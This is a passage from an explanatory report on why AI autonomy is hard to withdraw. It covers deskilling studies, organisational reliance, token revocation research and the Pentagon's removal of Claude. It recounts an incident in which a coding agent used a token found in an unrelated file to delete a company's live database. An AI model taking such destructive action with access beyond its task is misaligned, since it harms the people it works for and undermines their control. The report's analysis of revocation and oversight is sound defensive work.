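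Bonabi and colleagues found that in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back, the newest users still produced 8.5% less than before the ban. If losing the tool had been the only problem, their output should have recovered when it returned. Perhaps some had abandoned projects during the ban. The estimate is only marginally significant, though, so chance may explain it.

Many Italians got around the ban on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

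To check whether such workarounds had distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues looked only at the first week, when they assumed few people had one. The results were about the same. But the search data suggest that people looked for workarounds immediately, which weakens this check. Any evasion would make the measured effect smaller than that of a fully effective ban.

None of these papers had data on which developers used ChatGPT, so their estimates average developers who lost access to it with developers who had never used it. If a quarter of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, for instance, an overall drop of 6.4% would mean an average drop of about 26% among users.

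The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when the chatbot answered questions but did not act for people. There had been little time for developers to lose their programming skills or for employers to reorganise work around it. Italy's experience is therefore some evidence of the disruption when a tool disappears suddenly, but little evidence of what happens after years of reliance.

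### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths. AI systems can now point out possible growths during the procedure. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

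A drop of six percentage points matters a lot to patients. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the season or the kinds of patients who had an unassisted procedure.

A Norwegian trial has since tested this more directly by taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

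| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their results were about the same as before they had used it, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Using the AI had no lasting effect on their skill. A hospital in this position could withdraw the AI fairly easily, because it would lose only the benefit the AI had provided.

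The trial makes the Polish result less alarming but doesn't refute it. Because the trial included only six experienced doctors, their detection rate after the AI was withdrawn could plausibly have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A rate at the low end would mean a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. In contrast to the Polish result, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors with conventional training, though it compared only six people.

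Randomised experiments outside medicine have found worse performance after much shorter exposure. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of fraction problems, and half could ask an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% in the control group.

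That gap probably overstated the effect. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI had helped some weak participants reach that minimum. They repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap narrowed, with scores of 71% against 77%. In the first experiment, the AI group had also skipped more of the final problems, 20% against 11%, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a loss of persistence. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

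How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand. Someone who delegates work to an agent is more like the people who asked for answers.

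Still, Liu and colleagues probably measured missed practice and reduced effort more than lost ability, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on 11 problems without help, and the others had got used to an easier way of working. An hour's work might have removed the difference.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a programming library that none of them knew, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group scored 17% lower, which Anthropic, where both researchers work, equates to nearly two letter grades. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster. As in the fraction experiments, the result depended on how people used the AI, and using it did not guarantee a low score.

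The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert who stops practising gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice who always has help may never become good. Never-skilling seems the more serious obstacle to withdrawing autonomy. A refund approver who has been away for two years could probably catch up in a few weeks, but a new employee who has only watched the agent issue refunds would have to start from the beginning, and by then there may be nobody left to teach them. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was in debugging, a skill developers need to check an agent's code.

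Italy's ban on ChatGPT offers some evidence against this. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, and concluded that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. But they counted a language as a new skill once a developer had used it in a project, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested whether people understood the code they had just written. ChatGPT could easily help developers use new languages while harming their understanding of the code they write.

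### Is it harmless to lose a skill nobody uses?

Doctors' skills have always changed as medicine has advanced, and *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) treats this as a natural consequence of progress. In practical terms, a lost skill matters only if people may need it again. How much it matters depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long it would be out of action, and how important and urgent the task is. A patient in an emergency can't wait a day for a diagnosis the way a customer can wait for a refund. The paper also considers the worry that some skills are valuable in themselves, but this has little to do with whether an organisation can withdraw an agent's autonomy.

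*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accepts the loss of one narrow skill when the machine that replaces it is dependable. But it argues that language models may weaken several connected abilities at once, including writing, judgement and critical reasoning, and are not yet reliably correct across all of them. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, since models have improved a lot. Anthropic's test of permission requests also counts against it, because the testers were so bad at spotting dangerous commands that losing whatever skill they had would matter very little.

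An agent can keep running while it gradually gets worse at its job, as the retailer's refund agent did once people learned to cheat it, so somebody has to be able to notice. If nobody at the company could still tell a good claim from a bad one, the retailer might blame its higher losses on a bad season. Checking the agent would take far fewer people than replacing it, perhaps two or three who each judged a sample of claims every week. The retailer could probably let the rest of its staff forget how to approve refunds, as long as it kept those few in practice.

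With that, the retailer would know when to withdraw the agent's autonomy, but it wouldn't have enough people to do so. Regular drills could keep a larger group ready, but they would cost money.

### Posts and procedures

Organisations also build reliance into their budgets and rules, where it may last longer than any individual's loss of skill. Suppose the retailer's monthly benefit of $100,000 is the wages it saves by no longer needing 20 approvers at $5,000 each. The retailer first stops replacing approvers who leave, then moves the rest to other work, and at the end of the year the finance department deletes the 20 posts. A manager who wants to bring back human approvers now has to argue for a new budget of $1.2 million a year, against other uses of the money, before training anybody.

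Over the next two years the retailer grows and refunds increase by half. The agent handles the extra work at little cost, so nobody has reason to think about staffing. Going back would now take 30 approvers, 10 more than the desk ever had. The cost of reversal can therefore keep rising even after the last experienced approver has left.

Procedures change as well. The retailer might promise customers a refund within a minute, which human staff could not deliver. It might remove the chapter on judging claims from its training manual, and rewrite the complaints team's script for customers who already have their money. Each change is sensible while the agent is working alone, but someone would have to find and reverse all of them before people could take over. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people may lose the knowledge, resources or organisational capacity to operate without AI. Retraining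 staff restores their knowledge, but not the resources or organisational capacity.

People who rely on an agent may not notice how much their work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 software developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more of it, pasted in more material from outside and switched between tasks more often. Yet in a survey of 62 professionals who used AI, most reported higher productivity and little other change. The logs were anonymous, so it isn't possible to compare what one developer said with what that developer did. Still, a company that relies on staff to report how their work has changed will probably underestimate how hard it would be to withdraw the AI.

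### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of replacing support staff with AI and then hiring people again. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely with flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human.

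Klarna kept using the assistant, though. In November 2025, the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before Klarna changed its mind, and had saved it $60 million. Klarna had given customers a way to reach a person, while the AI took on more work. On the refund desk, this would be like letting an unhappy customer ask for a member of staff while the agent continued to issue refunds alone.

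A company can return some work to people when it decides that quality is too low, as Klarna did. But Klarna may have found this unusually easy. It had bought much of its support work from outside firms, which train people for many clients, and many people can answer questions about payments. A company whose staff had taken years to learn its particular machines or customers couldn't count on finding replacements so easily. Klarna also never tried to return all its chats to people, so its experience doesn't show how hard a full withdrawal would have been.

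### The case for treating reliance as a safety problem

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole countries. They use "AI lock-in" to mean that people rely on AI so excessively that they lose their skills and their ability to function independently, leaving society vulnerable if AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They argue that AI safety research has concentrated on making systems behave as people want and on regulating their social effects, and has neglected the danger of depending on them at all. A service failure or a conflict between states could turn many small dependencies into a national emergency. They want everyone from individuals to governments to prepare before reliance becomes irreversible.

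The lock-in that Kim and colleagues describe differs somewhat from the retailer's, because they are mainly concerned with people who lose AI without choosing to. The same preparations, such as a fallback, would help in both cases. But outages take more resources to prepare for because they come without warning, while an organisation that chooses to withdraw autonomy can take a year and return tasks to people one at a time.

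Kim and colleagues argue from detailed scenarios, which can show how a national failure might unfold but not how likely it is. The evidence on skill gives their argument mixed support. Shen and Tamkin's trial fits their account of individuals, but the Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing the AI as they had before getting it. The Italian ban is the nearest thing to a national test, and most developers seem to have got through it without much trouble. But the chatbot they lost was only four months old, and many found a way to keep using it. By April 2026, according to Anthropic, the average Claude Code user was spending 20 hours a week with the tool.

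## Why is a permission hard to revoke once other software depends on it?

Before the retailer's agent can issue refunds, an engineer has to give it access to the payment system. Other programs then start to use the refunds it issues, as staff and customers do. To revoke the permission, the retailer has to find everything that grants it and repair everything that relied on it. The manager who orders the change may know about only a fraction of each.

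### Accounts, tokens and scopes

The retailer has an account with a payment company, and anyone who can log in to it can move money. The engineer creates an access token for the agent instead of giving it the password. The token is a long string of characters that the payment company's system accepts in place of a login. Each token has a scope, which sets out what its holder may do. The agent's token might let it read orders and pay refunds of up to $20, but not change the retailer's bank details. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person approve such a scope on a consent screen and later revoke the token without changing the password.

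The platform determines how narrowly a permission can be scoped. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes four levels of access at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. An account token gives access to everything in a customer's account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to a single project or part of one. With OAuth, an outside app gets only the permissions the user explicitly granted.

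Once refunds are automatic, other companies can sell the retailer products that depend on them staying automatic. A courier might advertise that customers get their money back before the van leaves, because the agent pays as soon as the driver scans the parcel. The courier never holds the agent's token, so it isn't on the payment company's list of who has access. The retailer can look up who may issue refunds, but it needs its own register to find out which companies depend on them.

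### Finding every token

Revoking the permission starts with finding the tokens that grant it. The engineer may have made one token for the agent, another for testing and a third for a colleague's report, and any of them could be saved in a file on somebody's laptop. The payment company can list the tokens it has issued, but it may be hard to tell from a token's name what the token can do.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting some storage, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. According to an account on Bubbles, PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could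 also be used to delete live data. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered it.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the token had account-level access, the broadest kind. A narrower token was available, but Railway's process didn't make it obvious which to choose, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

PocketOS's experience is evidence that a company can lose track of the authority it has granted, not that revocation fails, since PocketOS wasn't trying to withdraw anything. But if it had decided the day before the incident that no agent should be able to delete a database, somebody would have had to realise that a token for managing domains could delete one.

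Customers' scripts had long relied on Railway to carry out any authenticated command immediately, including deletion. Railway's repair kept the delete command but added a 48-hour delay, during which the customer can undo the deletion. The retailer could similarly let the agent keep requesting refunds but hold each payment for a day. That would work for programs that only send a request, but it would break the courier's promise.

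### Stopping work already under way

Suppose the retailer has found the agent's token and revokes it during a busy sale. By then the agent has divided several thousand returns among sub-agents, which are other agents that follow its instructions but have their own tokens. It has also left a batch of refunds in the payment company's queue to go out overnight. The manager cancels the task and sees the program close, but the payment company still sends the refunds.

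*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) begins with a similar case. In MCP and A2A, two protocols through which agents use tools and pass work to one another, cancellation is a request and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. The manager's three observations would leave the following open at the refund desk.

| What the manager sees | What could still pay a refund |
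|---|---|
| A message confirming the cancellation | Work that the agent had already passed to other systems |
| The agent's program closing | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queues on other computers |
| The payment company revoking the token | Other tokens derived from it, and refunds the company had already accepted |

Revoking a token doesn't stop tokens derived from it from working. It also may not stop a refund that the payment company has already accepted, because the company checked the token when the request came in and may not check it again before paying.

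Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for closing these gaps. The retailer first makes what they call the cut, a record that the original permission has ended, after which nobody can create new authority from it. Every system that can pay a refund then installs a fence, which checks each refund just before payment and rejects any that relies on the ended permission. The retailer also has to account for each message travelling between systems. Checking that the agent's and the payment company's queues are empty would miss a refund that the agent has sent but the payment company hasn't yet received.

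Zhu and Wang's procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the permission is finished, it is still live, or nobody can tell. If the payment company doesn't answer, the verdict is that nobody can tell, however long the retailer waits.

Sub-agents that serve more than one department need separate treatment. For example, one might check photographs of damaged goods for both the refund desk and the warranty desk. If the refund desk's permission is withdrawn, deleting the sub-agent would stop legitimate warranty work, but leaving it alone might let it keep using the refund desk's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, the retailer reauthorises the sub-agent's remaining work under the warranty desk's permission alone, without widening what it may do. Any task that needs both permissions has to stop.

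In tests of the scheme, a program scheduled an action and then tried to complete it after being told to cancel. With cancellation alone, the late action went through in both tests. With a cut but no fence, it went through in the one test run. With both a cut and a fence, the system rejected it in both tests. The system also rejected late actions after a restart and from a process working with outdated information. All 17 tests came out as planned, but they ran on a local program with harmless records in place of payments. They show that the missing fence let the action through, but they don't measure how often real agents manage to act after a permission is revoked.

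Zhu and Wang prove that, under certain assumptions, the scheme never wrongly declares a permission finished. One assumption is that the organisation has a complete list of the systems through which the permission could act, which seems a lot to assume after PocketOS. The scheme also doesn't recover refunds the agent paid before the fence was in place.

### Repairing the software that expected refunds

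When staff start approving refunds again, the retailer's other software is still set up for refunds issued by the agent. The accounting program might mark every order as either refunded or not refunded, with no way to record a refund awaiting a decision. The fraud tool's baseline for normal activity may come from two years of refunds paid within seconds at all hours, so if staff approve 300 together on a Monday morning, it could flag them as an attack. The stock system reorders an item as soon as it is refunded, so it now reorders two days late.

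Each repair is ordinary programming. If five tools each need two engineers for a month, at $15,000 an engineer, the repairs cost $150,000, an eighth of the $1.2 million reversal cost in the earlier example. Coding agents can now do much of this work, which should lower the cost. They are little help with the courier, which has its own customers and contracts and would have to agree to change its product. Palantir faced a far larger rebuilding job with Maven, its military software, after the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal.

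The most useful evidence on how dependence by outside software makes permissions hard to revoke comes from two older cases, in which Microsoft and Google tried to remove permissions from other companies' software. Neither case involved AI agents. Each company owned its platform and could change it whenever it liked, but still took years.

### Twenty years at the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Security companies want their software to run there because it can watch and block almost anything on the computer, but a mistake there can crash the whole machine. TechSpot's *Microsoft plans to move security software out of the Windows kernel* recounts that Microsoft tried to move security software out of the kernel with Windows Vista, released to businesses in 2006.

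The 64-bit version of Vista stopped other companies' programs from altering the kernel's own code, a method that some security products used. Symantec and McAfee, two of the largest security companies, objected that this would favour Microsoft's own security products, and European competition regulators took an interest. Microsoft kept the restriction but promised official interfaces to replace the old method. Other companies' drivers could still run inside the kernel.

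Microsoft's commitments in Europe then made it harder for the company to withdraw others' access while keeping its own. In 2009, as part of a settlement of competition complaints, Microsoft agreed to give other security companies the same documented access to Windows that its own security products used. Years later, a Microsoft spokesperson cited this commitment to explain why the company couldn't close off Windows as Apple had closed off the Mac. The European Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law. The Commission seems to have had the stronger argument, because the commitment required equal treatment. Microsoft could have closed the kernel to others if it had also moved its own products out.

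That would have been a great deal of work. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* examined 2,069 Windows drivers and linked at least 1,608 of them to security products. The products that protect individual computers came from 637 companies.

In July 2024, a faulty update from one of those companies, CrowdStrike, crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, according to OSnews' *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel*. CRN's *Microsoft Won't Evict Security Vendors From The Windows Kernel Anytime Soon* reports that recovery took days because people had to repair each machine by hand. The outage was a strong argument for withdrawing their kernel access. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, wanted Microsoft to put "the walls back up", but he told Dark Reading, in *Microsoft boosts device security Windows resiliency initiative*, that everyone with kernel drivers, including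 Microsoft, would have to rewrite code.

Microsoft chose to leave the old access open and build an alternative that lets security products monitor files, running programs and system settings, and block harmful activity, without putting their own code in the kernel. Microsoft met the security companies in September 2024 and announced the plan that November. CRN's *Windows Will Enable Security Tools To Run 'Outside Of Kernel Mode'* noted at the time that Microsoft had not mentioned making the alternative compulsory. The alternative became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the crash.

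Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products that will adopt the new platform between late 2026 and mid-2027, including Microsoft's own Defender. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) points out that the move out of the kernel is only partial. CrowdStrike, whose update caused the crash, describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already have.

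Even withdrawing kernel access from a single driver can break other products. In April 2026, Microsoft blocked a driver with a known vulnerability, whose official reference number dates from 2023. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) warned that some backup programs relied on the driver and might no longer be able to open their saved disk images. A customer could have discovered this dependence while trying to recover a lost file.

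### Seven years to change Chrome's extensions

Google finished withdrawing a permission from extensions, the small programs that add features to its Chrome browser. Many of the most popular extensions block adverts. Under the old rules, known as Manifest V2, an extension could intercept each request a web page made and run its own code to decide whether to let it through. This also let an extension read or redirect much of what a person did online.

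In October 2018, Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. Most extensions would no longer be able to block web requests with their own code. Instead, they would give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome would apply them. Google said this would improve privacy, security and speed.

Developers of ad blockers objected within months. Raymond Hill, who created the popular blocker uBlock Origin, said the plan would end his extension in its existing form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the change would weaken privacy tools while still letting malicious extensions observe people's browsing. Critics also noted that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Google first proposed a limit of 30,000 rules for each extension, fewer than some popular blocking lists contained, but later raised it considerably.

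Chrome began supporting the new rules in January 2021. Google planned to switch off the old extensions in January 2023, but postponed this and began disabling them for ordinary users in 2024. It finished in the summer of 2025, when it removed the last exemption for businesses. Hill released a reduced version of his blocker that works under the new rules. Mozilla kept the old blocking method in Firefox, so people who wanted it enough could switch to that browser.

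| | Windows kernel | Chrome extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Security companies, with support from competition regulators | Ad-blocker developers and digital-rights groups |
| How long it took | Still incomplete 20 years after the first attempt | Almost seven years from announcement to final shut-off |
| What replaced the old access | Official interfaces outside the kernel, which companies may choose to use | Lists of rules that Chrome applies for the extension |
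| Who still has the old access | Security companies with approved kernel drivers | Organisations can still install extensions that block requests with their own code |

The outcomes probably differed more because of what would break than because of how determined each company was. A user whose extension stopped working saw more adverts, whereas a hospital whose security product stopped working could be open to attack, and its managers would blame Microsoft. The security companies were also large, and regulators were willing to listen to them. Google faced many small developers and controlled both the browser and the main extension store.

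Google offered a replacement before closing anything, and ran the old and new systems side by side for more than four years. When Microsoft stopped programs from altering the kernel in Vista, it had only promised replacements, but after the CrowdStrike crash it built the alternative first. A retailer withdrawing its own agent's permission has fewer people to persuade and could move much faster. A payment company that wanted to stop every customer's agent from issuing refunds would be in a position closer to Google's. If those customers no longer employed anyone to issue refunds, the company's position would be closer to Microsoft's.

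The retailer can revoke the agent's token within minutes if it is willing to accept broken software for a few weeks, as it might be after a large fraud. If the agent is only somewhat worse than people, the retailer will want a replacement working first, and the agent will keep its permission until then.

### Ending an agent's authority without losing the account

Permission is even harder to revoke if the agent has no token of its own. Many agents work inside a person's or company's existing account, sometimes with the same login. If the retailer gave its agent the password to the payment account, the retailer could remove the agent only by changing the password, which would also cut off every employee and program that used that password. If the agent were built into the account with no separate control, the retailer might have to close the account and lose its payment history, which would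 give it good reason to keep an agent it no longer trusted.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that account holders should never face this choice. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy act in the holder's name, using only privileges the holder already has. The holder must be able to end the proxy's authority "without terminating the underlying account relationship". Without effective revocation, they write, delegating a task starts to resemble giving the account away. Revocation should cancel the agent's active credentials, stop its pending work and, where the rules require it, lead to the deletion of data it has collected.

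This seems right, and OAuth already provides part of it. But a company could offer a prominent "remove agent" button that revoked only one token, and Zhu and Wang's late payments show that stopping pending work requires more than that.

Zhang and Xu present this requirement as a principle of good design. Their mathematical model is instead about whether the platform or the user should decide if agents may operate an account at all. If a platform can ban agents whenever it likes, users and agent companies invest less in them, because the platform could wait until they had spent the money and then shut them out or demand a share, a problem economists call hold-up. In all 14 variations of the model that Zhang and Xu simulated, agent companies invested less when the platform had control than when users did. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate the argument, so the simulations give little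 indication of how large the effect is in any real market.

Giving users complete control would create a different problem, because their agents can harm the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certifying agents. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could suspend one for documented reasons such as a data breach. The provider would normally get notice, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal. Emergency suspensions would take effect immediately and last for a limited time.

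The proposal makes withdrawal easier for the account holder and harder for the platform. That is reasonable if the main danger is a platform protecting its own business, as critics suspected Google of doing with ad blockers. It is less appealing if a whole class of certified agents turns out to be unsafe and the danger is hard to document, because the platform would have to justify withdrawing their access while they kept working. Companies that had built products on certified access would be among those asking it to wait.

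## What happened when AI systems already in use were ordered out?

The US government forced AI models out of use twice in 2026. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to remove it. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took two new models offline within hours. Customers began regaining access 19 days later. Neither order required anyone to return work to people, so both cases are better evidence about replacing a model than about withdrawing autonomy. The Pentagon case is still useful because Claude had become part of software the military was relying on in a war.

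### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run on the US military's classified networks. Anthropic got it there in 2024 by working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic won AI contracts from the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic's was worth $200 million. Its three rivals therefore had Pentagon contracts well before the dispute began, but until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks.

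Palantir built Claude into Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. How much autonomy Claude had is less clear, but the Pentagon seems to have given it some over data and code and none over weapons. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, who thought the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. But military developers had built agents with it to sift through large amounts of data, and many used Claude Code to write software.

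### The dispute and the order

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that both categories had many grey areas and the military could not argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions covered broad areas of use and would not involve the company in operational decisions.

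On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejected what the Pentagon called its final offer. The next day, on the eve of the war with Iran, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). He allowed six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 5 March, the Pentagon announced that it had formally notified the company of the designation (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026).

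Hegseth first wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei said the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers read it similarly, and Microsoft kept working with Anthropic on other projects.

The Pentagon removed Claude because the supplier would not allow some uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open, including weapons with more autonomy than Claude had ever had. It was not trying to give AI less to do, and its order didn't require anyone to show that people could do Claude's work.

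The military's reliance on Claude made the Pentagon more anxious about its supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, recalled when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access could mean. An organisation that can't do without a function may respond by reducing its dependence on AI or by finding a supplier it trusts more. The Pentagon chose to find another supplier, so it remained as dependent on AI as before.

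### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. The work built around the model took much longer. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. A workflow is a series of automated tasks, where each step often uses the previous step's output. If a new model words its answers differently or leaves out a detail, a later step can fail, so someone has to test the whole series again. One of Reuters's sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

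On 12 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). Five days later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The military kept using Claude there after blacklisting Anthropic. One expert told Reuters this was "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued it.

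Replacement models also needed security approval before they could run on classified networks. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Kahn described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months.

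The removal as a whole took less time than Saunders had estimated. He was describing the usual process, and the Pentagon was in a hurry. This is a reason to be careful with estimates of how hard a system will be to remove when nobody has yet tried. Contractors who have just built something around a model know how much work it took, but they may underestimate how quickly an organisation can rebuild it when its leaders treat the job as urgent.

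Some staff were also "slow-rolling" the replacement, a Pentagon technologist told Reuters, because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The amount of work to replace was therefore growing during the phase-out. Developers were frustrated at the prospect of losing the agents they had made. One IT contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor also said that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

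The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the change, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months were up. Some military users were preparing to go back to Claude once that happened. This is like the retailer that puts off withdrawing its agent in case next month is better. Had the two sides settled in May, an agency that had waited would have avoided paying for the change and perhaps for changing back. Anthropic's lawsuits gave those who waited another reason to hope.

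An official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to query large data sets had in some cases switched to doing it by hand with tools such as Excel, and called the shift wasteful. This is the only part of the case that resembles a withdrawal of autonomy. It suggests that people could still do at least some of the work after a year or two with Claude, but more slowly. Searching a spreadsheet is a common skill, though, so this is weak evidence about whether people could take back harder tasks, such as judging what a satellite image shows.

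Replacing a model can also cause new errors. People who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A retailer that changed the model behind its refund agent would face the same problem on a small scale, because the few staff it kept to judge a sample of claims would need time to learn which mistakes the new model tended to make.

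### The deadline and the courts

The six months ended at the end of August. By then the order's legality was in doubt, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws and the company had challenged both designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The other designation remained in force, and the Pentagon kept removing Claude.

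On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The same worry would apply to any model the military couldn't do without, whatever its supplier's views on surveillance. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. They argued that the security label was a pretext for punishing the company and that the ruling would threaten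 every defence contractor.

Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use at the start of that month, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳's (2026) article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. The sources were referring to the military's main intelligence system, where Claude helped sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets. That description fits Maven, which Michael had said months earlier was free of Claude.

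Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have switched Maven to other models by the summer while some units kept running older workflows that still called Claude. Michael might also have been counting systems that had a replacement available, while the BBC's sources were counting people who still used the old one. Michael had led the failed negotiations and had good reason to describe the move as quick and easy, and the unnamed sources may have opposed it. Still, several people seem unlikely to have invented continued use of Claude if Maven had dropped it months before, and central officials often don't know everything that people are running. A retailer that revoked its agent's main token could likewise wrongly believe it had cut off the agent if a colleague's report still used another token.

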